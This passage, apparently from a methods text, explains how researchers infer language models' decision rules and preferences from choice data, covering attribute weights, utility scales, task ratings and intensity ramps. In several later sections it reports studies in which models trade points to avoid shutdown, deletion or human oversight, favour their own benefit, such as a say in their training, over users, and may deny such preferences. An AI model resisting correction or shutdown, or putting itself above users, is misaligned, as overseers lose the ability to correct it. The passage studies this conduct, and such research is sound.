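Each d is 1 if X is better on that attribute, −1 if Y is better and 0 if they tie. The β that multiplies it is the attribute's weight, and β₀ captures any tendency to choose the option labelled X regardless of its attributes.

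The rates above are enough to recover the weights by hand. Rates of 62%, 82% and 12% correspond to log-odds of 0.49, 1.52 and −1.99. If β₀ is zero, the three pairs give three equations:

- β_pay − β_hours = 0.49
- β_pay − β_com = 1.52
- β_pay − β_hours − β_com = −1.99

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives β_com = 2.48. The coefficients for pay and hours are then 4.00 and 3.51. Dividing the three coefficients by their total of 9.99 gives the original weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With real data, the regression finds the weights that best fit hundreds of choices.

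The total also measures consistency, because a more consistent chooser has larger coefficients. If a model answers with a single letter, doubling the temperature halves every coefficient but leaves the shares unchanged. An experimenter should therefore use the shares to compare two models and report the totals separately.

### Testing the fitted weights

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted such weights to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended thinking. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the prompt asked for the drug with the better five-year patient outcome. Every choice involved a trade-off, because each option beat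 the other on at least one attribute.

Freedman and Toni estimated separate weights for each model, setting and subject from 400 problems, then used them to predict choices on 100 new ones. They wrote each problem in four versions that varied the order of the attributes and the options, and the models answered each version three times.

| Rule | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 80.4% |
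| Equal weights, counting the size of each difference | 69.2% |
| Tallying | 63.4% |

Ties explain part of the gap between the fitted weights and the simpler rules. If the researchers drew the levels evenly, tallying would produce a tie on 36% of these problems and the equal-weight rule on 25%. When a rule tied, it picked option A by default, which matches the model's choice about half the time because each problem also appears with the options swapped. Excluding ties, tallying would predict about 71% of choices and the equal-weight rule about 76%.

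A score of 80.4% is also close to the maximum. Across versions and repeats, two replies to the same problem picked the same option 73% of the time, so a rule that ignores order and labels could be right at most about 84% of the time, even if it predicted the more common answer to every problem.

The comparison doesn't include take-the-best, but the fitted weights give some evidence against it. When Qwen3-14B chose between policies without thinking, effectiveness had 40% of the total weight, compliance and safety had 22% each, and ease of implementation had 16%. If the model had strictly followed take-the-best with effectiveness first, effectiveness would have had more weight than the other three combined.

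Accurate predictions don't prove that the model used the attributes in this way, so Freedman and Toni also tested the attributes one at a time, either deleting an attribute from both descriptions or setting it to "medium" for both options. Neutralising effectiveness changed 46% of Qwen's policy choices, and neutralising reliability, the attribute with the largest weight, changed 38% of Ministral's software choices. Removing attributes with larger weights generally changed more choices. Ranking the attributes by weight and by effect gave the same order for Ministral, while for Qwen the two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring attributes.

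### Comparing the weights with stated reasons

A simpler method is to ask the model which attribute decided its choice. Freedman and Toni told the model to name the single most important attribute right after its answer. They compared the named attribute with the attribute that contributed most to the fitted prediction. An attribute's contribution was its weight multiplied by the difference in favour of the predicted option. The two attributes matched in 61.0% of replies. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to score how decisive each attribute was, and the top-scoring attribute matched in 61.3%.

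Although there are four attributes, the options often leave a model only one or two sensible reasons to give. A model that chose the safer drug can't reasonably cite efficacy if the other drug was more effective. By a rough calculation, a model that named a random attribute from those favouring its choice would match the fitted weights in about half of all replies. The actual rate was 61%, so the stated reasons contain some information about the weights, but not much more than a plausible guess would.

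Some of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. In the quarter of cases where their contributions were closest, the stated reason differed from the fitted one 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where the gap was largest. When the two disagreed, the fitted weights better identified which attribute affected the choice. Freedman and Toni examined 314 such cases, and deleting the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice in 59% of them. Deleting the attribute the model had named changed it in 36%, not far above the 27% rate at which two replies to an unchanged problem differed.

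The stated reasons were not arbitrary, though. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of replies. Thinking also seemed to help, raising the match between stated and fitted reasons in all nine comparisons for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. The match fell in all three comparisons for Ministral, but its thinking version was a separately trained model.

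Common sense could produce much of this agreement. A model may choose the more effective drug, and also say that efficacy matters most, because both responses are typical of the text it learned from. Its report would then be accurate without being based on how it made the choice.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ruled this out by training models on decision weights that common sense can't predict. They made up 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine, and for each one drew random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the product. They then trained the models to choose as each character would, using examples that never stated the weights.

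The researchers then compared three sets of weights for each character: the ones they had drawn, the ones they estimated from the model's choices with a logistic regression, and the ones the model reported. To get the reported weights, they asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it had weighted each attribute and averaged its answers to 24 prompts. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B at two points in its training.

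| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of recovered weights with drawn weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of reported weights with recovered weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model was already choosing largely by the right weights but couldn't report them. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9, but never reported their weights accurately. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the reported weights even tended to correlate negatively with the real ones, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

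Before this training, all but the smallest model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense shaped both the reports and the choices. This supports explaining Freedman and Toni's 61% the same way.

Where a model stores the weights may affect whether it can report them. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate. They also found that models that reported accurately had more overlap between the parts of the network involved in choosing and in reporting. Some inaccurate models had as much overlap as some accurate ones, so the measure can distinguish groups but can't reliably judge a single model. Because the researchers trained these models to follow a linear rule, the study can't show that models without this training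 follow one.

### Recording what a model looks at

Fitted weights summarise many choices and don't describe the steps behind any one of them. Suppose one model noisily adds up all three attributes of each job offer, with k at about 2. Another decides each reply by a single attribute drawn at random, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and draws again if the offers tie on it.

| Pair | Noisy weighted sum chooses X | One random attribute chooses X |
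|---|---|---|
| Pay against hours and commute | 40% | 40% |
| Pay against hours | 53% | 53% |
| Pay against commute | 58% | 62% |

Only the last pair separates the two models, and the experimenter would need more than a thousand replies to tell 58% from 62%. But one model uses every attribute each time and the other uses only one, so she could distinguish them much faster if she knew which attributes each had looked at. In experiments with people, psychologists get this information by hiding the options' details and recording which ones a participant opens.

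Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, adapted this method to language models. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick chose between a safe option and a gamble in four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The wording described the outcomes as gains or losses. Depending on the condition, a model could open no information cards before choosing, or up to two, three or four of seven. The cards were labelled cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who is affected. The study had no one-card condition for the models.

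Most models opened the "worst case" and "reliability" cards first. With a limit of two cards, GPT-4.1 opened "reliability" in 92% of runs and "worst case" in 89%. It almost never opened the cards on cost, timing or side effects, so their contents can't explain its choices. Choices alone could not have ruled out these attributes.

Two models can open the same cards and still choose differently. The table compares GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini when they could open four.

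| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Opened "worst case" | 99% | 95% |
| Opened "reliability" | 100% | 86% |
| Opened "benefits" | 82% | 86% |
| Opened "who is affected" | 72% | 74% |
| Chose the safe option, gain wording | 100% | 100% |
| Chose the safe option, loss wording | 96% | 34% |

Under the loss wording, GPT-4o-mini usually gambled and GPT-4.1 almost never did, even though they read nearly the same information. The cards a model opens show what information its rule could have used, but not whether the rule used all of it or how it combined the pieces.

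The cards can't separate the three rules either, because nearly all of them favour the safe option. Only the "benefits" card points to an advantage of the gamble. Tallying, the weighted sum and take-the-best would therefore all choose the safe option for most sets of cards. This imbalance also makes the main result harder to interpret. Without cards, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. With two cards this gap shrank in every model, but the cards may have pushed the models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to the wording. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap fell from 60 to 36 points with two cards and then grew to 66 with four.

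The design also provides little evidence about when a model stops looking, which is central to take-the-best. The models had to name all their cards before seeing any of them, and nearly always used their full allowance. The 198 students who saw the same scenarios opened cards one at a time and could stop at any point. They opened at most one card in 41% of decisions and all four in 44%. Stopping after one card is consistent with a rule that uses a single reason, but students may also have stopped because they were bored. The loss scenarios always came last, and students opened all four cards in 34% of those decisions, compared with 54% in the gain scenarios.

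An experimenter could test for take-the-best in a model by revealing one card at a time and letting the model choose after any of them. The cards should favour different options, so that stopping early can lead to a different choice from reading them all.

### When reasoning changes the rule

Letting a model reason before it answers can change which rule fits its choices. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this with a public goods game. Four players have 100 points each and either keep them or contribute them to a group project. The project doubles the points and divides them equally among the four. Each contribution therefore returns 50 points to the contributor and adds 100 to the group's total. A player should keep its points to maximize its own score and contribute them to maximize the group's total.

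GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered directly, but in 33% when the prompt required 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut its contributions by more than half. The direct answers fit a rule of maximising the total payoff, while many of the reasoned ones fit a rule of maximising its own.

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies:

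| Without extended reasoning | Contributed | With extended reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% |

In the first three pairs, the reasoning model also had different training, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The Claude pair uses the same model with thinking on or off, and the fall there was only six points. DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points even without reasoning. The experiment on GPT-4o alone is therefore the strongest evidence that reasoning itself changes the rule. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the effect sizes may differ in current models.

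The change can lower a group's earnings. In a ten-round version of the game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions.

The reasoning steps may also have added a criterion that the prompt didn't contain. GPT-4o wrote its own steps, and in the one example that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that answers accordingly is following an instruction it wrote itself. On this reading, the result shows that GPT-4o tends to bring up self-interest when it analyses a game of this kind, but not which choice better reflects its preferences.

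A single game also can't establish that the model follows either rule, but the experimenter could test this by varying how much the project multiplies contributions. With four players, contributing raises a player's own payoff only if the multiplier is above 4, and raises the group's total only if it is above 1. A model that maximises its own payoff should start contributing at a multiplier of 5, and one that maximises the total should stop at 0.5. A model that contributes at every multiplier is following neither rule. Li and Shirado's results suggest that o1 doesn't simply maximise its own payoff, because it contributed somewhat more when it started with more points, and the number of points shouldn't matter to a player who only compares the two payoffs.

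### Several rules can fit the same choices

Even perfect choice data can't always show which rule a model followed. If the weights for pay, hours and commute are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones. The weighted sum then picks the same offer as take-the-best for every possible pair in the job example, even though the two rules use different amounts of information.

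The three rules can also be versions of one rule. When Jagadish and colleagues ran their automated system on human participants, it arrived at a rule that raises each validity to a power γ before adding:

$$w_i = v_i^{\gamma}$$

With γ at 0, all weights are equal and the rule becomes tallying. With γ at 1, it is the ordinary weighted sum, and with a large γ it becomes take-the-best. With the weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the rule switches from choosing Y to choosing X at a γ of about 2.6 in the pair where Y has better hours and a better commute. This rule predicted choices from an older human study more closely than any of the three standard rules did. For a language model, too, estimating how unequal the weights are may be more useful than deciding which of the three rules it follows.

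Rules that predict choices equally well can still imply different reasons for them. Freedman and Toni repeated their analysis with two statistical models that were more flexible than the original, and each of the three predicted between 80.4% and 80.6% of new choices. But the original and the most flexible model differed on the main attribute in 7.5% of cases. An experimenter who reports which attribute drove a particular choice should therefore check whether another well-fitting model identifies the same attribute.

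All three of these models also assume that only the difference between two levels matters, so they treat a step from low to medium safety the same as one from medium to high. A language model that avoids low safety but gives no weight to improvements above medium would break this assumption, and its choices would look noisier than they are. Jagadish and colleagues similarly found that people gave more weight to an advantage between two low ratings than to an equal advantage between two high ones. An experimenter can test for such unequal weighting by giving each level its own coefficient.

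How a prompt describes the attributes may also affect which rule a model follows. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Binz and colleagues in which people learned to choose between options with several attributes. People who knew how the attributes ranked in importance tended to decide by a single one. Those who knew only whether each attribute was good or bad weighted them equally, and those who knew neither used a weighted combination. If language models respond the same way, an instruction that lists attributes "in order of importance" could lead a model to use take-the-best when it would otherwise weigh them all.

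The fitted weights may also depend on the objective stated in the prompt. Freedman and Toni's prompts told the models to optimise a given objective, such as patient outcomes over five years, so the weights describe how the models pursue that objective. A model asked only which drug it would choose might give safety more weight. Freedman and Toni also asked for the single most important attribute, which may have encouraged the models to decide by one attribute. In Atkinson and colleagues' study, the weights belonged to the characters, so they don't show how the model would choose for itself.

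An experimenter can test whether a rule carries over from one prompt to another by fitting weights to a model's choices under the first and using them to predict its choices under the second. Suppose weights fitted to a model's choices between drugs under the instruction "Choose the drug with the better five-year outcome" predict 80% of new choices under that instruction, but only 58% of its open-ended choices, made when the prompt names no criterion. Weights fitted to the open-ended choices predict 78% of new ones. The model is then about equally consistent in both conditions but follows a different rule in each. If the open-ended weights had also predicted only 58%, that would have shown that no weighted sum of these attributes describes the open-ended choices well.

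## Turning many choices into a preference scale

Attribute weights can describe choices between drugs or job offers because every option has the same attributes. They don't help with a choice between receiving a kayak and seeing global poverty fall by 10%. For outcomes this different, an experimenter can record only how often a model picks each outcome over the others. If a single ranking explains those choices, she can fit a utility scale to them and use it to predict choices she hasn't tested.

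### The Thurstonian model

One way to fit the scale is the Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It is a random utility model in which the utility of each outcome follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

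Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose every variance is 1, so the denominator is √2, and a language model chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 69% of the time. Φ reaches 84% at 0.99 and 69% at 0.50. The mean of A is therefore 0.99 × √2 ≈ 1.4 above the mean of B, which is 0.50 × √2 ≈ 0.7 above the mean of C. A is then 2.1 above C, so the model should choose A over C about 93% of the time, since Φ(2.1/√2) ≈ 0.93.

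If the language model picks A over C only 60% of the time, this scale has failed to predict its choices. The experimenter can be more confident of this with more calls. The observed rate is about 2.3 standard errors from the prediction with 20 calls per pair, and more than five with 100.

An outcome gets a large variance when the choices involving it are erratic. If the variances can differ, the formula can predict anything from 69% to nearly 100% for A over C, depending on their values. An observed 75% would then fit a single scale, but 60% still would not.

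Chiu and colleagues ranked values using Elo ratings, which follow the same idea but replace Φ with a logistic curve. The Bradley–Terry model does the same. In this example the logistic curve predicts 92%, so the choice of curve matters little. None of these scales has a natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, changes no prediction. An outcome with a utility of 2 is therefore not "twice as good" as one with a utility of 1.

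### A scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstonian scales to models' choices among 500 outcomes. Some outcomes concerned the model itself, such as receiving $500,000 or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others the world, such as an asteroid impact or a rise in interest rates. In each prompt, the researchers described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply only with "A" or "B". They counterbalanced the order of the outcomes and usually sampled ten replies to each prompt at temperature 1.

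With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. To reduce the number of model calls, the researchers fitted a scale to a random set of pairs, then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They report results for 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, although their appendix lists 28 open-weight ones. The newest models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

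Coherence rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and a fitted scale predicted more of their choices on pairs not used to fit it. They also produced fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%.

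A model could come close to that figure with a crude ranking that most people would share. Suppose a model sorted the 500 outcomes into five equal classes, from terrible to wonderful, always chose the outcome from the better class, and chose at random between outcomes in the same class. Three outcomes could then form a cycle only if they all came from the same class, which gives a rate of 1%.

Neither the cycle test nor the accuracy test checks the distances on the scale. Mazeika and colleagues reduced each choice rate to a winner before computing accuracy. The model that picks A over C 60% of the time instead of 93% would pass both tests, since A is the majority choice either way and the three choices form no cycle.

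A test with lotteries provides better evidence about distances. The researchers compared the utility that a model's choices implied for a gamble, such as a 50% chance of 100 dollars, with the average utility of the gamble's possible results. That average is meaningful only if the distances between utilities are meaningful. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This also happened when the prompt gave no probabilities, for example when a model compared a party's victory in an election with the victories of individual candidates.

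The researchers also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the prompt itself created the scale by repeating the measurement with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded questions, with different option labels and after long records of programming work. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the overall order is stable. But a correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact depends mostly on the extremes, so it can stay high even when choices between similar outcomes change.

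On pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever order the options came in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers argue that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. Their evidence is that averaging the answers from the two orders made the scales fit much better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models' habit of choosing one letter hid a weak preference.

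### What an exchange rate measures

A utility scale can also answer questions that the experimenter never asked directly, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues described outcomes as N units of a good X and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

They then looked for the quantities at which two goods have the same utility. GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life as much as roughly ten Christian lives. Measured in years of healthy life, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly.

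Exchange rates are easy to misread. Suppose two goods have the same slope a, all variances are 1, and the exchange rate is ten to one. The two utility curves then differ by a × ln 10, which is also the difference in utility between ten units and one unit of either good. When the goods are lives saved in two countries, the exchange rate therefore compares the model's preference for one country with its preference for saving more people.

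| Slope a | Picks one life in the favoured country over one in the other | Picks ten lives over one in the same country | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95% | 95% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 79% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 63% | 10 to 1 |

In the top row, the model has a strong national preference and a strong preference for saving more people. In the bottom row, it has a mild national preference, and the number of lives barely affects its choices. Both rows give the same ratio. Experimenters should therefore publish the slope and the choice rate for equal numbers alongside the ratio. They should also check the ratio directly by asking the model to choose between one life in Japan and ten in the United States. If the scale is right, the answers should split about evenly.

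The researchers checked that the curves fit and dropped any good whose error exceeded a set limit. A close fit shows that utility rises smoothly with quantity, but not how steeply.

### Pairwise choices between tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an experiment to find out which tasks Opus 4 favours. Researchers showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The tasks were synthetic and varied in difficulty, expected impact, topic and type. After 75 rounds, the researchers computed an Elo rating for each task.

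Some "tasks" told the model to do nothing or to end the interaction, and the average rating of these opt-out tasks is the zero point of the scale. Without a zero point, the ratings show only which tasks the model chose more often than others, and it might have avoided all of them if it had been able to opt out.

Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below the baseline, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. Opus 4 also favoured tasks that let it do as it liked, and it had a weak preference for easier tasks. The topic and type of task made no consistent difference. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and help with the rest, so we would also expect this pattern from training alone. Training models to help may explain the low baseline too, since doing nothing is rarely a helpful reply.

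For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, researchers used 3,600 synthetic tasks. They based 3,170 on clusters of real requests and used the other 430 to cover unusual cases, such as harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose its own topic. They ran 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar scores. If every task took part in every round, there were 90,000 comparisons, or about 1.4% of all possible pairs. Another language model scored every task on seven dimensions, including difficulty, harmlessness and how much agency the task allowed.

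Mythos Preview favoured harder tasks, and its ratings correlated more strongly with difficulty than any other model's in the comparison. It was also the only model with a significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency. Anthropic interprets the difficulty result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones, since difficulty correlated with complexity (0.83) and novelty (0.76). A follow-up supports this interpretation. Inventing a language was among the model's favourite tasks, and inventing a musical or ecological system was just as attractive, but the language task became much less attractive when it was reduced to a simple vocabulary list.

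This looks like a reversal of Opus 4's lean, but Anthropic changed the tasks and how it scored difficulty between the two cards. Comparisons on the same tasks are more reliable, and in the 2026 set the link between preference and difficulty seemed to grow with capability. The trend has not been steady, as the later Claude Opus 4.8 favoured easier tasks.

Anthropic also tested how much the ranking depends on the question. Its standard prompt leaves the choice between two tasks entirely to the model. Other versions used casual language without asking the model to carry out its choice, placed the tasks in a queue shared with other AI agents, or asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. The rankings from these versions correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89. A criterion instruction, which asked which task would be most helpful, produced a ranking that correlated with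 the model's ordinary preferences at only 0.48. This gap suggests that the model did not simply choose the most helpful task when the choice was open. It had also favoured an art project about an animal's senses over a cheap water filter, even though its reasoning described the filter as more useful.

### Choices between sequences of tasks

If ratings measure how much a model favours each task, they should also predict its choices between bundles of tasks. An independent test of this had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between single tasks, and then between two sequences of two tasks each, without having to carry any of them out. The tasks were five of the highest-rated and five of the lowest-rated from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like."

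The test fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to the choices and set "Do nothing" at zero. If ratings add up, a task rated 1.5 followed by a task rated 0.5 should be rated 2 as a sequence. The sums correlated with the ratings of the sequences. But half of the ten ordinary tasks were harmful, including making a deadly virus and sabotaging nuclear power plants. Any sensible chooser would rank two harmful tasks below two harmless ones, so some correlation was almost certain.

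One exception is Haiku, which ranked "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences made from those same tasks. If each task is better than nothing, doing two should be better still. Haiku may count length against a job, or it may have read "Do nothing" differently when it appeared in a sequence. Either way, ratings of single tasks would poorly predict how the model would choose a day's work.

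Each task's rating had the same sign whether the models answered in free text or in a fixed format, but its size sometimes differed substantially. This was partly because both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when answering in free text, which left little data at the bottom of the scale.

### Raising a cost until the choice changes

An intensity ramp needs only one kind of outcome in different amounts, rather than the many comparisons between many outcomes that pairwise scales need. The experimenter offers the model points or money with a drawback attached, then makes the drawback worse step by step until the model stops accepting the offer.

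Keeling and colleagues (2024) introduced a version of this for pain and pleasure, summarised in *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025). A model plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. Researchers tell it that picking 3 will cause it pain of a stated intensity or, in another version, that picking 2 will bring it pleasure. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain, whether the prompt gave its intensity in numbers or words, but not to gain pleasure. GPT-4o gave up points for pleasure, but avoided pain only when the prompt gave the intensity as a number. Some models seemed to read "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely".

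Mikaelson and colleagues replaced pain and pleasure with events that could actually happen to an AI system: shutdown, deletion, less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight and free time. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all six categories, which makes 48 combinations. Each model answered 50 times at each intensity from 0 to 10. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to the probability of picking 3:

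$$\ln\frac{P(3)}{1 - P(3)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{rank}$$

The switching point, −β₀/β₁, is the rank at which the model is equally likely to pick 3 or something else. For GPT-4o and deletion, β₁ was −0.95 and the switching point was 3.89. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o picks 3 in 86% of replies at rank 2, 47% at rank 4 and 12% at rank 6.

Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 combinations. But a significant effect can be small or erratic, so the researchers also sorted the combinations by the size and shape of the change.

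| Pattern | What it requires | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | A large, smooth change in one direction | 1 |
| Threshold | At least a medium change in one direction, which may be sudden | 4 |
| Weak | A significant change of any shape | 17 |
| None | Anything else | 26 |

The top two rows cover the 5 of 48 combinations in which Mikaelson and colleagues see a meaningful preference structure. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences, but three features of the study's design make that conclusion less secure.

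The researchers' prompt gave the models the goal of getting as many points as possible. A model that always picked 3 was following that instruction, and the researchers counted it as showing no trade-off. As with the criterion instructions for dictator games, such a result is weak evidence of what the model would do if the prompt did not specify a goal.

The rule for the top two rows is also very strict, because the rate of picking 3 must never rise from one intensity to the next. Chance alone can produce a rise when each rate is based on 50 replies. GPT-4o's rate of picking 3 varied by 90 percentage points as capability restrictions became more severe, yet the combination counts as "weak" because the rate rose at least once. By a rough calculation, a model that followed GPT-4o's fitted curve exactly would break the rule more than half the time.

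The only adaptive case was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to capability restrictions. That prompt described the 0-to-10 scale in terms of shutdown time, so it is hard to know whether Gemini was responding to the threat of restrictions or the threat of shutdown.

The four threshold cases also show that a model can have coherent preferences without being willing to make trade-offs. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped picking 3 as soon as there was any chance of deletion and ignored every other downside. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a risk of deletion up to about 45%. Both patterns fit a stable ranking, but they differ in how much weight a small risk of deletion carries.

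The researchers tested whether the models avoided shutdown only because it would stop them from earning points later. They told the models that the current round was the last and collected 10 replies per intensity. Gemini's choices hardly changed, which suggests that future points were not the reason. For GPT-5, the effect of capability restrictions was no longer significant, which the researchers interpret as a sign that later rounds had influenced its choices. But the coefficient moved only from −0.20 to −0.16. This test had a fifth of the data, so an effect of that size would no longer be significant even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

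### The price of a user's time

Ramps can also measure how a model values things on someone else's behalf. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models to act as an assistant that makes decisions for a user. In one scenario, the user has arrived for an appointment and can get money back by waiting longer. The model answers only yes or no. They raised the payment from 0.10 to 1,000 euros in 100 steps, asked five times at each step, and defined the price of the inconvenience as the payment the model accepts half the time.

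The models' answers usually switched sharply from no to yes at some payment, so each model seemed to have a definite price. For an hour's wait, the price ranged from 0.20 euros for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 11.09 euros for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, it was 4.77 euros for Claude and 148.74 euros for GPT-4o, while Mixtral 8x22B answered no to every offer.

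The prices changed when the researchers altered the wording. The table gives the price of the same hour, in euros, when the user asks in the first person and when the original prompt is in French or Chinese.

| Model | Original prompt | First person | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 6.14 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 3.95 | 4.26 |
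| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 7.40 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 90.32 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 16.34 | 5.94 |

Cedro and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.7 for Claude's original price, which measures only the variation between replies to that one prompt. Switching to the first person lowered the price by more than four euros. Their results are compatible with the strong correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found across languages for GPT-4o, because a model can rank outcomes in the same order in English and French and still give a 40% higher price for an hour in French, as GPT-4o did.

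Some answers did not fit any sensible price. Most of the models turned down free money in at least one scenario, for example by refusing 1,000 euros for a wait of zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, the models often called the offer suspicious, as people sometimes do. Some models also rejected payments of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 euros while accepting slightly smaller ones. A fitted curve hides these refusals, so experimenters should check the raw acceptance rates before quoting a price. Asking the models to reason before answering removed many of these oddities, but it also lowered most of the prices and made the switch from no to yes less sharp.

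### Coherent answers and stable preferences

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from how well their scales fit the models' choices that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". The method supports this conclusion because each answer came from a separate query, so the models could not have stayed consistent by remembering earlier choices. Something stable must have produced the answers, and in the largest models it also shaped most of the replies to open questions.

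Consistent choices could still reflect how a model interprets the question rather than a preference. A model that has learned how people write about poverty, asteroids and kayaks could use that knowledge to answer consistently which outcome is better. The fitted scales became more alike as models became more capable, and the researchers suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. We would expect this convergence whether the models were drawing on their knowledge of shared opinions or had adopted those opinions as their own, so it can't show which is true.

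In the same study, the researchers placed a line such as "You are Joe Biden" before the question and fitted scales to the answers of the simulated politicians. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13, so changing a single line of the prompt could produce a very different scale. Phelps and Russell argue that every prompt calls up some character, so the scale measured without a politician's name may belong to the assistant character that developers train.

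Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show that a model's choices can be consistent under one prompt and still depend on that prompt. Anthropic asked the model to choose between changes that would benefit it, such as a say in its own training, and small services to users, such as saving someone a few hours. Across 30 rewordings and orderings of each question, the model departed from its most common answer only 8% of the time. It chose its own benefit in 59% of cases when the prompt asked plainly, and in 83% or 91% (the card gives both figures) when the prompt began by saying that the company's welfare team was asking. An experimenter who used only one of these openings would have found a steady preference and missed that its strength depended partly on the opening.

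Mythos Preview and the other models ranked in the same order, from most to least willing to put their own benefit first, whichever opening the prompt used. That order is therefore better evidence about the models than any of the percentages. When the alternative was preventing a small harm, such as someone receiving an insult, Mythos Preview chose its own benefit only 12% of the time under the welfare-team opening. That opening had raised its rate in the other comparison, so the low figure is unlikely to come from a prompt that discouraged the model from favouring itself.

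## Testing whether a preference survives a change of context or method

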